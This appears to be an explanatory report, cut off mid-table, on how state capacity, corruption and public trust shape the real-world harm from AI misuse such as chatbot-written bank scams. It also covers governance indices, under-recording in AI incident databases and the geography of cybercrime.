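# How state capacity, corruption and public trust change the harm from AI misuse

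## What does it mean for institutions to change the harm from AI misuse?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to harm other people. The user may be a criminal, a political campaign or a government, and the harm may be stolen savings, a disabled hospital network or a lie that voters believe. How severe the harm is depends partly on the AI system and partly on the country where it occurs, especially that country's police, banks, courts and officials.

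In an invented case, a fraudster asks a chatbot for a text message that appears to come from a bank and tells customers to move their savings to a "safe" account. The chatbot writes it in two languages, and the fraudster sends it to phones in two countries. In the first country, phone companies block most copies, but one reaches a retired teacher, who transfers $1,000. An hour later she has doubts and calls a fraud line, and her bank contacts the receiving bank in time to save half the money. In the second country, nobody filters messages, and another retired teacher makes the same transfer. She finds no fraud line, the officer at the police station wants a bribe before he will record her complaint, and by evening the money is gone.

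*Realised harm* is the damage that occurs in a country, whereas developers' safety tests mostly measure what a tool could do in principle. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, call such tests an imperfect proxy for risk because the tests leave out how attackers behave, whom they target and the path from the attack to the damage. The two teachers received the same message from the same fraudster, and only the path from the attack to the damage differed.

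### Capacity, corruption, organised crime and trust

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. *Good Data on Good Government*, an essay from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, divides it into the ability to raise taxes, keep order and provide public goods. To fight fraud, a state needs detectives who can trace payments and a regulator that phone companies obey. Cybersecurity capacity is narrower and covers the laws, skills, institutions and technical means for preventing cyberattacks and recovering from them. A government with either kind of capacity may choose not to use it, for example by leaving open a scam call centre that it could close within a week.

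Corruption is the abuse of public office for private gain. In The Diplomat (2020), political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang objected to indices that give each country a single corruption score. Ang separates petty theft, grand theft, speed money (small bribes that hurry an official along) and access money (large rewards for valuable privileges). These types affect fraud differently. Petty extortion by police keeps fraud victims from getting help, while paid protection lets a scam business keep operating, and most of its victims may live abroad.

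Organised crime means groups that commit crimes together over a long period for profit. It overlaps with corruption when officials take part in the crimes or protect the groups from inside the state. Such officials are known as state-embedded actors. They are the most common type of criminal actor in the Global Organized Crime Index, according to Lucente (2026) in *The Crime & Justice Quarterly*, a bulletin from a United Nations research institute.

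Institutional trust is people's confidence in bodies such as government, courts, police, banks and the news media. The OECD's *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), which reports a survey in 38 countries, defines trust as a belief that a person or institution "will act consistently with their expectation of positive behaviour". That belief can be wrong, as when people trust a police force that is unable to help them. Someone who trusts the police will probably report a theft sooner, but that trust can also hurt them, because they may be more willing to obey a caller who pretends to be a police officer.

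All four can vary independently, so a single scale from good government to bad would not capture them. Ang's figures, in IMD's *Why has China's economy grown despite corruption*, put China and India at nearly identical overall levels of corruption, but speed money dominates in India and access money in China. Ang attributes part of the difference to state building, since Beijing began broad administrative reforms in 1998. China therefore combines considerable capacity with considerable corruption. A government like that could break up a fraud ring quickly, but a well-connected ring might bribe officials to leave it alone.

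A weak but trusted state is harder to document. Mexico may be one, since it is one of only eight countries in the OECD survey where a majority had high or moderately high trust in the national government, and Mexicans named crime and violence most often as a national problem. But worry about crime is weak evidence of low state capacity. Swedes also named crime most often, at 51%, and few people would call Sweden a weak state. The Mexican figures also cover only city dwellers, who were interviewed in person, while respondents in nearly every other country answered online.

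### Where institutions enter the arithmetic

A simple formula keeps the pieces of realised harm apart:

*net harm = attempts × chance of success × loss per success × (1 − share recovered)*

Risk modellers already break the harm from AI misuse into factors that could be estimated by country. Murray and colleagues built nine risk models of cyberattacks, each based on the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. They then estimated how AI changes each number, using human experts for one model and language models in place of experts for the others. With the AI systems of 2025, estimated total risk rose in seven of the nine models. No single factor accounted for most of the rise, and the team advises against basing decisions on the exact figures. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a similar equation with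 an added term for the conditions under which a developer releases an AI model, and its quantities vary by route of attack and release condition. Neither approach has a separate term for country, but both could include one without new mathematics by giving each factor its own value for each country.

The share recovered is treated as a separate factor because banks and police have so much control over it. When a bank refunds a customer out of its own funds, the bank takes on the loss and the thief keeps the money. Their combined loss falls only when somebody takes money back from the thief.

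*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to match institutions to the terms. It takes AI's capabilities and spread as given and examines how a society can still reduce the damage, grouping the responses into avoidance, defence and remedy.

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts. Police and courts do this by making fraud risky. Bernardi and colleagues count the threat of punishment as avoidance, even though prosecution comes after the crime, because the threat deters people beforehand. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. Phone companies' filters reduce the number of messages that arrive, and bank warnings or public education reduce the chance that a message works once someone reads it. Remedy limits the harm after a theft succeeds, through measures such as a fraud line, a fast freeze on the receiving account, or a court order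 to return the money. The loss from each successful theft depends partly on rules such as transfer limits and partly on how much money the victim had.

Corruption can damage any of these. An official can sell protection to the sender, a regulator can take money to overlook a phone company that filters nothing, and a clerk can tip off the owner of an account before the freeze. Public trust affects whether people heed a warning and whether they call within the first hour.

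### The offender's country and the victim's country

Police in the fraudster's country are best placed to make an arrest, while the filters, warnings and fraud lines are in the victim's country. A state can therefore run its own institutions well and still receive many fraud attempts from a place where officials ignore the crime. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes weakly regulated jurisdictions as inadvertent sources of AI harm that spreads internationally, leaving even well-governed states exposed. This is a legal argument, not a measurement, but it is consistent with Lucente, who reports that online scam operations tend to relocate under police pressure and may settle where governance is weaker.

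Recovering money often depends on a third country, where the money ends up. The *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) places Switzerland and Singapore among the least corrupt countries in the world, but Transparency International, which publishes it, notes that both have faced scrutiny for helping to move dirty money, which the index doesn't cover. Co-operation between governments on AI incidents is also patchy. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), fewer than 30% of the countries it assessed have relatively stable arrangements for notifying one another of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

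This makes it hard to estimate the effect of institutions by comparing countries. Standard methods assume that what happens to one unit doesn't affect the outcome for another. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, call this assumption non-interference and note that it can fail with vaccination, since vaccinating one person also protects their neighbours. Cross-border fraud also violates the assumption, but the spillover is harmful. If scammers in country C start using AI to target country B, losses in B rise even though B's institutions and its own use of AI haven't changed. A study that compares each country's governance score only with its own losses would miss C's effect on B.

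### Dollars or ratios

Some invented numbers show what it would mean for institutions to change the harm from AI misuse. Countries A and B each receive 100,000 scam messages, and each successful scam costs the victim $1,000 before any recovery. In A, 0.1% of messages succeed and victims recover half their money. In B, 0.3% succeed and victims recover 5%.

- A loses 100,000 × 0.001 × $1,000 × 0.50 = $50,000.
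- B loses 100,000 × 0.003 × $1,000 × 0.95 = $285,000.

Now suppose AI lets the scammers send four times as many messages to both countries. If A's phone companies respond by blocking half of the extra 300,000 messages, 250,000 arrive in A.

| Invented scenario | Loss in A | Loss in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $50,000 | $285,000 | $235,000 |
| Attempts quadruple in both | $200,000 | $1,140,000 | $940,000 |
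| A blocks half of its extra attempts | $125,000 | $1,140,000 | $1,015,000 |

When attempts quadruple in both countries, AI costs A another $150,000 and B another $855,000. It is correct to say that AI did far more harm in B, because B lost more additional money, and also that AI had the same proportional effect in both countries, because losses rose fourfold in each.

The disagreement is about effect modification. An effect modifier is a condition that changes how much harm a given increase in AI capability causes, not just how much harm there was before. Igelström and colleagues give the example of asbestos, whose effect on lung cancer may differ between smokers and non-smokers. Whether an effect differs between groups can depend on whether researchers measure it as a difference (the additive scale) or a ratio (the multiplicative scale). When attempts quadruple and nothing else changes,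 losses quadruple in both A and B, so institutions modify AI's effect in dollars but not as a ratio. Once A's filters respond, A's losses rise only 2.5-fold while B's rise fourfold, so institutions modify the effect on both scales.

Let *H* be a country's loss before AI, and suppose AI multiplies the number of attempts by *m*. The new loss is *mH*, so the ratio of new loss to old is *m*, however good or bad the police are. The increase is (*m* − 1)*H*, which is larger where *H* was already larger. Institutions that were already better before AI make the increase smaller by reducing *H*, but they don't change the ratio. To change the ratio, institutions have to alter what AI does to one of the terms, as A's filters did.

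Igelström and colleagues note that if two things both cause an outcome, effect modification will appear on at least one of the scales. So if AI and institutions both affect fraud losses, institutions almost certainly modify AI's effect on some scale. Researchers still need to find out which scale and by how much.

The two scales can also rank countries in opposite orders. Suppose AI quadruples losses in A but only triples them in B, perhaps because scammers had already reached most people in B. A fares worse by ratio, but B loses more extra money, $570,000 compared with $150,000. *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, warns of such reversals. It reports general agreement that the additive scale suits public health for yes-or-no outcomes such as a diagnosis, but considers the multiplicative scale right for its own questions about mechanism. By the same reasoning, a government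 with a fraud budget to spend, or a developer deciding whether to release a model, has reason to count dollars and victims. A researcher who wants to know whether good policing reduces AI's effect should look at the ratio. Counting dollars can also understate the harm in poorer countries, where $1,000 may be half a year's income.

But AI misuse can add more harm where institutions are better. Suppose AI doesn't change the number of attempted thefts but helps thieves move money so fast that the recovered share halves in both countries. In A, the share falls from 50% to 25%, and the loss rises by half, from $50,000 to $75,000. In B, it falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the loss rises by less than 3%, from $285,000 to $292,500. A's loss rises more in both dollars and percentage terms because B was recovering so little to begin with. Whether strong institutions protect a country from AI misuse may therefore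 depend on whether AI increases the number of familiar attacks or defeats existing defences.

Nobody has a reliable real-world figure for the multiplier. Lucente finds no systematic, comparable evidence on how widely criminals use AI or how much it helps them. Institutions also affect how much a country benefits from AI. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) concludes that AI works best where infrastructure is reliable, schools are good and institutions are strong. A country like B may therefore lose more to AI misuse and also benefit less from AI.

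### How researchers measure institutions

Most widely used measures of government quality come from asking people what they think. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators cover more than 200 economies from 1996 to 2024 and score each on six dimensions: whether citizens can choose their government and hold it to account, how safe that government is from violent overthrow, how well public services and policy work ("government effectiveness"), how well the state regulates business, how far people obey the law, and how far officials abuse their power for private gain. Researchers often use government effectiveness as a stand-in for state capacity, although it measures perceptions of public services and policy rather than the capacity itself.

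Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, set out the current method. The team takes more than 400 indicators from 35 sources, among them household surveys, surveys of firms and expert ratings from development banks, charities and commercial risk companies. It rescales every indicator to run from 0 to 1 and averages each source's questions on a dimension, so that a source with forty questions counts no more than a source with two. A statistical model then treats each source as a noisy reading of something nobody can observe directly:

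*y = α + β(g + ε)*

Here *y* is the source's rating of a country, *g* is the true level of governance and *ε* is error. The constants *α* and *β* correct for a source that rates generously or uses a narrow range of ratings. The estimate of *g* is roughly an average of the corrected ratings, weighted by 1/*σ*², where *σ* is the typical size of a source's errors. A source with half the typical error of another therefore gets four times the weight. The team then converts the estimates to a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 represents an imaginary country with the worst possible rating from every globally representative source and 100 represents one with the best.

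Each score has a margin of error, and in 2024 only a little over 60% of country pairs had clearly different scores. The scores also change slowly. Between 2004 and 2024, about 7% of economies clearly improved on a typical dimension and about 6% clearly declined. Capable AI tools have existed for only a few of those years, so researchers have few changes in the scores to compare with the tools' arrival. The World Bank says the scores are often too coarse to guide specific reforms.

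The Corruption Perceptions Index is simpler. Transparency International's *Short Methodology Note* lists 13 sources, all of which report the views of business people or country experts. The organisation converts each source to a common scale, on which the 2012 average was 45 and the standard deviation was 20, and then averages each country's scores with equal weight. A country needs at least three sources to appear. In the latest edition, published in February 2026, Denmark has the best score at 89 out of 100, Somalia and South Sudan have the worst at 9, and the average across 182 countries and territories is 42.

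Agreement between the corruption index and the Worldwide Governance Indicators is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share sources. Jiang and colleagues leave the corruption index out of their own calculations because it compiles other people's data, but at least eight of its 13 sources also feed directly into the Indicators.

The OECD measures public trust with a survey in which people in 33 member countries and five candidate countries rated their trust in various institutions from 0 to 10. An answer of 6 or more counts as high or moderately high trust. On average across the members, 40% had high or moderately high trust in their national government, while 43% had low or no trust. More people trusted the police, courts and armed forces. The difference matters for fraud, because a victim deciding whether to report a theft has to trust the police, not the national government. In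 most countries, the OECD survey filled quotas of online respondents instead of sampling at random. The World Values Survey covers more than 100 economies, but Jiang and colleagues note that its rounds in any one country are typically about eight years apart.

Trust scores also depend on both how a government performs and what people expect of it. The OECD describes its survey as a record of how people view government action relative to their expectations, to be read alongside measures of performance. People who expect little may report more trust than people who expect a lot and get most of it.

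Indices of countries' readiness for AI seem more relevant, but they disagree with one another. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (2026) cites a comparison of seven such indices that found average correlations of only 33 to 47%. Part of the problem is that a single national score hides gaps between city and countryside, men and women, and rich and poor.

### Why the scores follow national income

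Rich countries rank as the least corrupt and poor countries as the most corrupt, as Ang complained, and governance scores in general show much the same pattern. Some of this pattern surely reflects real differences between countries. Jiang and colleagues cite research in which the quality of governance strongly predicts income and growth, and money in turn pays for crime laboratories and for salaries that make bribes less tempting.

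Some of it may come from the raters. An expert who scores a country's courts also knows whether its economy is growing and whether its airport works, and those impressions can influence the score. Averaging many sources cancels independent errors but not errors the raters share, and the weighting formula then counts the raters' agreement as precision. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) treats correlated perception errors as a key issue in the method. The current team excludes expert ratings that openly draw on other sources. This prevents open copying, but raters can still share a prejudice without having read each other's work.

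A corruption score also depends on what it counts. Ang objects that a single score combines petty bribes to low-level officials with expensive favours involving senior ones. Ang finds that the second form dominates in the United States and South Korea as well as China. An index that also leaves out the laundering of money stolen from other countries will tend to make rich financial centres look less corrupt than they are.

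The link between institutions and income seriously complicates the study of AI misuse, because income also affects harm directly. People in rich countries keep more money in online accounts and rely on more connected services. Their greater exposure, meaning how much there is to attack, attracts more attacks and raises the loss from each successful one. Income is a confounder, a shared cause of both institutional quality and harm. A simple comparison could show well-governed countries losing more to fraud even if good institutions reduce losses at every level of income.

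Adjusting for income only partly separates the effect of good government from the effect of wealth. It relies on rich countries with bad government and poor countries with good government, and there are not many of either. And if good government made a country rich, and wealth then changed its losses, adjusting for income removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

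## Do international figures measure harm or only the recording of harm?

Even a perfect adjustment for income would not fix the figures for harm. A capable state can look worse than a weak one because it records harm more completely. If the second retired teacher refused to bribe the officer, police statistics show one theft in the first country and none in the second.

### From the victim to the dataset

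Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record and pass it on, and then the database's compilers have to pick it up. The losses along the way multiply. For AI misuse, a rough version is:

*recorded harm = actual harm × share noticed × share reported × share recorded × share published × share attributed to AI*

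Each share applies to whatever survived the step before.

State capacity affects whether an intrusion is noticed at all, because noticing one takes activity logs and people who read them. Even rich governments can miss an intrusion. Several US federal agencies did not notice the SolarWinds intrusion for months, according to Vergara Cobos (2024) in *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*, a World Bank book.

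Reporting depends more on trust, since victims who expect the police to ignore them have little reason to come forward. Companies also consider their share price. Vergara Cobos cites research on American firms whose value fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after they promptly disclosed an attack, compared with 3.56% when they kept quiet and outsiders found out. Some of that gap may arise because firms hide their worst attacks. Still, a firm that keeps quiet avoids the loss if nobody finds out, and discovery is less likely where there are few regulators and journalists.

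India requires organisations to report a major cyber incident within six hours, but it has no comprehensive AI law. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) attributes under-reporting in critical infrastructure partly to existing AI incident databases being voluntary. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the European Union and California required reports of AI incidents specifically, with New York due to follow in 2027. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports they receive.

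Corruption distorts the figures most obviously when police record complaints. An officer can refuse a complaint or take a bribe to lose it. Even an honest force may record an online fraud as ordinary theft if it is overworked.

Counts of publicly disclosed incidents also leave out attacks that victims keep quiet. According to Vergara Cobos, public administration accounts for about 36% of publicly disclosed cyber incidents in developing countries, whereas incidents in rich countries are spread more evenly across sectors. Attackers may prefer government targets where politics is unstable, but the difference may also reflect weak disclosure rules, which Vergara Cobos raises as a concern. A private company with no duty to disclose can hide an attack more easily than a tax office that stops working.

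Attributing harm to AI is harder still. The teacher can't tell whether a chatbot or a person wrote the message, and her bank may not care. Finding out takes forensic skill or help from the AI's developer, and an investigator in a poor country may have neither. AI misuse can also be overcounted, since a reporter may blame AI for an ordinary fraud because that makes a better story.

This adds up quickly, as an example with invented shares shows. Countries A and B have 100 and 300 victims, the same numbers as before AI in the earlier example.

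| Invented example | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 100 | 300 |
| Notice the theft | 90% | 80% |
| Report it | 50% | 10% |
| Police record the report | 90% | 50% |
| Authorities or media publish it | 80% | 50% |
| Someone attributes it to AI | 50% | 20% |
| Cases in the dataset | 16 | 1 |

B has three times as many victims and about a thirteenth as many recorded cases.

Nobody knows what share of incidents each country fails to record. Vergara Cobos estimates that over 40% of cyber incidents of all kinds probably go unreported, but even if that is right, a worldwide figure can't correct a comparison between countries. If every country missed 40%, every count would be too low by the same proportion and the ranking would still be correct, but it can be wrong if one country misses 20% and another misses 90%.

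### Recorded AI failures in ten rich democracies

State capacity can also keep harm out of the record. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that a well-organised administration may handle problems internally, so that they never become public. The title refers to imperial Chinese ministers who controlled what information reached the emperor.

Niu tested the idea on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. The outcome was whether the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection built mainly from news reports, contained any incident for a country in a given year. Niu measured digital administration with the previous year's Online Service Index, the part of a United Nations index that rates how far a government has put its services online. The model allows for a steady trend and compares each country with itself over time, so fixed national differences such as language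 do not affect the result.

A rise of 0.1 in the index of digitised services, which runs from 0 to 1, went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that any incident was recorded (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498, 80 observations). This result is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. Niu also ran a conditional logit, a model that can use only countries that recorded incidents in some years but not in others. That left six countries and 48 observations. The coefficient was −6.337 (p below 0.05), so the odds of any recorded incident fell by nearly half for each 0.1 rise in the index.

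The number of incidents per head barely changed with digitised administration (coefficient −0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu concludes that digitised administration makes incidents less likely to surface, but doesn't reduce their number once some have surfaced. That conclusion depends on the per-head model covering only years with an incident. The paper describes it that way, but the model uses all 80 observations. If all 80 had an incident, the other models would have had no years without incidents to explain. The per-head model therefore seems to include such years, which weakens Niu's conclusion.

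Niu concedes that the data can't rule out the possibility that capable states record fewer failures because they have fewer. A clean record could mean that a government fixes its problems or that it hides them. Niu's counterexamples are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which automated the pursuit of supposed welfare debts, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Both states are highly digitised, yet harm built up for a long time before it drew much public attention.

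The country counts themselves may be unreliable. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) reports that AIID had no field for the affected country in May 2024. Anyone who counts its incidents by country has to assign the country some other way, and an incident in which an American chatbot harms an Italian user could be counted under either the United States or Italy.

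Niu's data cover ten rich democracies, so they can't answer the question for poor countries. These governments were already capable, and their newspapers could report a failure once it leaked, so the data show what happened when good online services got somewhat better. A country that opens its first cybercrime unit may well see recorded incidents rise because it has started counting them. Smoother administration might begin to keep failures out of the news only much later. Recorded harm could therefore rise and then fall as capacity grows, and a sample of rich countries would show only the later fall.

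The measures don't quite fit the question either. The Online Service Index measures services such as online applications and payments, not whether the police investigate fraud. AIID covers all kinds of AI failures, including accidents and biased software, so deliberate misuse is only part of what Niu counted.

### Lower corruption, higher costs

Estimates of money lost also make well-governed countries look worse. Songsrirote (2025), in *Socioeconomic Determinants of Cybercrime Costs*, studied 33 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 2012 to 2023. A score 10% higher on the Corruption Perceptions Index, where higher means less corrupt, went with cybercrime costs about 16% higher (coefficient 1.5697 in a logarithmic model, p = 0.018).

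Better records could produce this result. Songsrirote's cost figures are annual damage estimates in billions of dollars from Statista, a commercial data company, not a tally of individual losses. If those estimates are based on reported crime, countries where victims report more will have higher totals.

Less corrupt countries also have more money to steal. The model includes household debt, unemployment and internet use, but not national income or population, and it uses each country's total cost instead of the cost per head. The corruption score may therefore be a proxy for wealth. Songsrirote's related explanation is that better-governed countries do more of their business online. That does not fit well with the model's finding that wider internet use went with lower costs, although the share of people online is a poor measure of how much money they keep there.

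The effect may also be real. Songsrirote suggests that people in countries with little corruption grow complacent and take fewer precautions. That's plausible, but the study doesn't measure precautions. Of the three explanations, wealth seems the most likely.

Better data could distinguish between these explanations. If differences in recording explain the association, it should disappear when researchers ask random samples of people in every country the same questions. If wealth explains it, it should disappear when researchers divide losses by the money people hold in online accounts. If complacency explains it, the association should remain after both checks, and people in less corrupt countries should also fall for harmless test messages more often.

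A wider sample gives the opposite result. Using 2022 data for 85 countries, Vergara Cobos estimated that moderately corrupt countries had 76% fewer disclosed cyber incidents than highly corrupt ones, other things being equal. If highly corrupt states also record less, the true gap is wider. But 2022 was unusual because Russia invaded Ukraine. Disclosed incidents rose by about 80% worldwide, and many of the additional incidents hit those two countries, both of which score badly for corruption. The two studies also don't strictly contradict each other, because Vergara Cobos counted incidents across rich and poor countries, while Songsrirote added up dollars within a mostly rich group.

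### Which way each source leans

Other sources also have gaps, but their errors tend to be in different directions, so a pattern found in several of them is more credible than one found in a single source.

| Source | What it tends to miss | Likely error in comparing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Police records | Victims who stay away, complaints that officers don't log | Weak, corrupt or distrusted states look safer than they are |
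| Victim surveys | Harm that victims haven't noticed or won't admit | Smaller error, but many poor countries have no survey |
| Expert rankings | Places and crimes the experts don't know | Countries with a bad reputation look worse |
| Company telemetry | People and devices without the company's products | Rich, well-connected countries look more heavily attacked |
| Media-based databases | Slow, small or non-English stories | Large English-speaking countries look worse |

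Victim surveys come closest to measuring harm, because victims can answer them without reporting the crime to the police. Vergara Cobos notes that such data usually have limited coverage in developing countries. Expert rankings such as the World Cybercrime Index mostly concern where offenders work, so they can't replace data on losses.

Telemetry, the reports that security software and online services automatically send to their makers, often counts blocked attempts, which are not harm. Security firms also have a commercial reason to make threats look large. AI developers' figures have a similar weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that the number of accounts Anthropic bans reflects how much the company invests in detection. A country's count could rise just because a developer hired someone who reads the country's language.

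### What the AI incident databases cover

Public data on AI misuse come mostly from the news. In 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in AIID and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). AIM also lists 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) used 1,478 entries from a third collection, the AIAAIC Repository.

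AIM is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on "reputable international news outlets" through a platform that processes more than 150,000 articles a day. AIID relies on volunteers, who mostly send in articles they happen to read. Of its 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. In 2024, Agarwal and Nene found that four named people had submitted about half of its incidents.

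All three collections rely heavily on English-language sources, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which used them to study 1,331 incidents involving children. Some AIID contributors search foreign news with translation tools, but *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) warns that incident databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies and organisations. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that the incidents in AIID are not representative of AI harms worldwide.

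In May 2024, AIAAIC listed 905 incidents and attributed 424 of them (46.9%) to the United States, 59 to Britain, 53 to China and 21 to India. Britain had about sixty times as many recorded incidents per head as India. British people may use AI more than Indians do, but that is very unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference.

Heavy news coverage can also inflate a count. AIM groups articles within a four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a month later may be counted as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases involving chatbots and self-harm in 2025, they found 77 matches. After they removed duplicates and stories about general trends, three individual cases remained.

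Trends over time are also hard to interpret. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, public attention brings more reports into AIID, but routine incidents stop being news, which pushes the count down. An OECD presentation, *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), found that reported AI incidents are increasing but their share of all detected AI-related events is stable. Much of the increase may therefore come from the growth of AI and of news about it.

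Databases of ordinary cyber incidents show that searching in more languages finds more cases. The University of Maryland's database relies on English-language websites and covers only a third of the countries in Sub-Saharan Africa. World Bank researchers searched the news in 98 languages and found about twice as many incidents, with a somewhat smaller share in rich countries. Only about 40% of incidents overlapped. Yet the split between rich and poor countries stayed similar, so language can't be the only reason poor countries appear so seldom. News searches in any language also miss attacks that journalists never hear about.

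### A study that could separate harm from recording

Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. For the bank scam, the question might be how many of the adults who have a mobile-banking account and received a scam message lost money this year. Their method could not classify the trend in deliberate misuse such as cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose what they do and failed attacks go unreported.

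A better study would measure the same harm through both a survey and official records. Researchers would ask random samples of adults the same questions in perhaps twenty countries that differ in income, corruption and police capacity. The questions would cover whether people lost money, how much they lost, how much they recovered and whether they told anyone. Researchers would then look for the same kinds of cases in police and bank files. If the survey implies 10,000 victims and the police files contain 400, the police recorded 4% of them. Researchers could then compare the amount of harm and the share recorded separately with the quality of each country's institutions.

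Surveys of adults miss attacks on companies. Researchers could estimate the number of these attacks with capture–recapture, a method that uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many cases are missing from both. Suppose banks list 600 frauds against companies, the police list 200, and 60 are on both lists. The police list then includes 10% of the banks' cases. If the lists are independent, it also includes about 10% of all cases, so the total is about 2,000. Two news-based databases would not be independent, because they miss the same unpublicised attacks, and the estimate would be too low.

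Repeating the survey would help separate the effect of AI from changes in recording. When a government opens a fraud-reporting line, recorded cases should jump at once because more are being recorded, while the number of victims in the survey stays about the same. When a voice-cloning tool spreads, losses in the survey should rise, mainly from phone scams. Researchers could then check whether losses rose more where institutions were weaker, both in dollars and as a ratio of later to earlier losses. Biases that stay constant within a country would largely cancel out of the ratio.

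If 1% of adults lose money to these scams in a year, such a study would need about 7,700 respondents per country in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%. It would need several times as many to show that one country's rise was larger than another's.

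## Why does cybercrime cluster in some countries?

Even a perfect survey of victims would not show where the offenders live, because few victims find out. Technical traces can mislead. *Mapping the global geography of cybercrime with the World Cybercrime Index* (Bruce, Lusthaus and colleagues, 2024) quotes an example in which an offender in Romania controls hijacked computers in the United States, which send out spam with links to fake websites in China. An investigator could trace the emails to the United States or the websites to China and miss the offender in Romania. Court records name only the offenders who were caught, and a country with many convictions may simply have diligent prosecutors.

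Bruce and colleagues therefore asked people who track cybercriminals for a living.

### How the World Cybercrime Index works

The team contacted 245 specialists in cybercrime intelligence and investigation, and 92 completed the survey between March and October 2021. Each had at least five years' experience and a good reputation among their peers. Academics and writers who don't track offenders themselves could not take part.

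The survey covered five types of crime committed for profit: selling technical products such as malware (malicious software), attacks and extortion, theft of data and identities, scams, and cashing out or laundering the proceeds. For each type, participants could name up to five countries as the most significant sources. They then rated each country's offenders from 1 to 10 for impact, professionalism and technical skill. A country's score for one type of crime is:

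*score = average rating × share of experts who named the country × 10*

If half the experts name a country and their ratings average 8, the country scores 8 × 0.5 × 10 = 40 out of 100. The overall score works the same way, using the ratings and nominations for all five types.

| Country | Overall score | Highest-scoring type of crime |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 58.4 | Technical products (82.2) |
| Ukraine | 36.4 | Technical products (53.0) |
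| China | 27.9 | Technical products (40.2) |
| United States | 25.0 | Data and identity theft (30.4) |
| Nigeria | 21.3 | Scams (52.2) |
| Romania | 14.8 | Data and identity theft (22.5) |
| North Korea | 10.6 | Attacks and extortion (25.3) |
| United Kingdom | 9.0 | Cashing out and laundering (21.6) |

Countries differ much more in how often experts nominated them than in how highly experts rated their offenders. Ghana's offenders received about the same average rating as Romania's, but Ghana's overall score is only 3.6. Calculating back from the scores gives about 96 nominations out of a possible 460 for Romania and about 23 for Ghana. A country that experts seldom think of will score low, however skilled its criminals are. The formula also does not adjust for population, which probably helps push large countries up the list.

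Of the 88 experts who gave a nationality, 66 were European or North American, eight were African and three were South American. All spoke English. They rated their own countries slightly higher than others did, but 83% of nominations went to other countries, so bias for or against their own countries can't explain much. It is harder to rule out that the experts relied on countries' shared reputations. Bruce and colleagues are reassured that their top countries match those in detailed case studies, but the experts and the people who wrote those studies may have learned about the same places from the same police operations.

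Britain's eighth place deserves particular caution because it depends heavily on cashing out. Britain scored below 8 for every other type of crime. Some participants were unsure whether to name the country where the organisers live or the one where the money is cashed out, so a foreign gang's use of a London bank account might count against Britain. North Korea's place is also odd, because the survey told participants to leave out state-based actors, yet very few North Koreans can use the global internet without the state's permission.

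### A poor fit with weak states

Weak government alone does not explain why cybercrime clusters in some countries. Somalia and South Sudan share last place in the Corruption Perceptions Index, but neither is in the top 15 of the World Cybercrime Index, while the United States and Britain are in the top eight. Russia and China also rank high, and neither lacks police or technical expertise.

In Dark Reading's *Nigeria, Romania Ranked Among Top Cybercrime Havens*, a commentator from the security firm Sophos attributes Romania's cybercrime to a well-educated population and links with nearby cybercrime centres such as Ukraine, Russia and Moldova. He says Romania co-operates when other countries want to shut down a criminal operation, though it is perhaps not very proactive.

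Countries also specialise in different types of cybercrime. Russia and Ukraine scored highest for technical crimes, while Nigeria scored more than twice as high for scams as for anything else. One explanation might not cover both types, because they require different things. A ransomware group, which locks victims' files and demands payment, needs good programmers and police who leave it alone, while a romance scammer needs patience, a phone and fluent English.

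Somalia may be missing partly because the experts know little about it. But it also has fewer of the connections and skills that cybercrime requires. Hardly anyone there has learned to code, so bad policing doesn't lead to many hackers.

### What the regressions count

A regression estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding others fixed. Researchers have run several on the geography of cybercrime, but they counted different things. *Routine activity theory and malware, fraud, and spam at the national level* (Kigerl, 2021) sorted 871,146 spam emails from 2012 into fraud, malware and less serious spam, and counted each kind by country. *Macroeconomic Analysis of Malware* (Garg and Camp, 2017) used Microsoft's data on infected Windows computers. *Exploring the global geography of cybercrime and its driving forces* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2023) mapped internet addresses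 blocklisted as malicious. *Determinants of Cybercrime Originating within a Nation* (Srivastava, Das and colleagues, 2020) studied how often cybercrime originates in each country.

| Study | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Kigerl | 120 countries | More internet users per head went with more of all three kinds of email |
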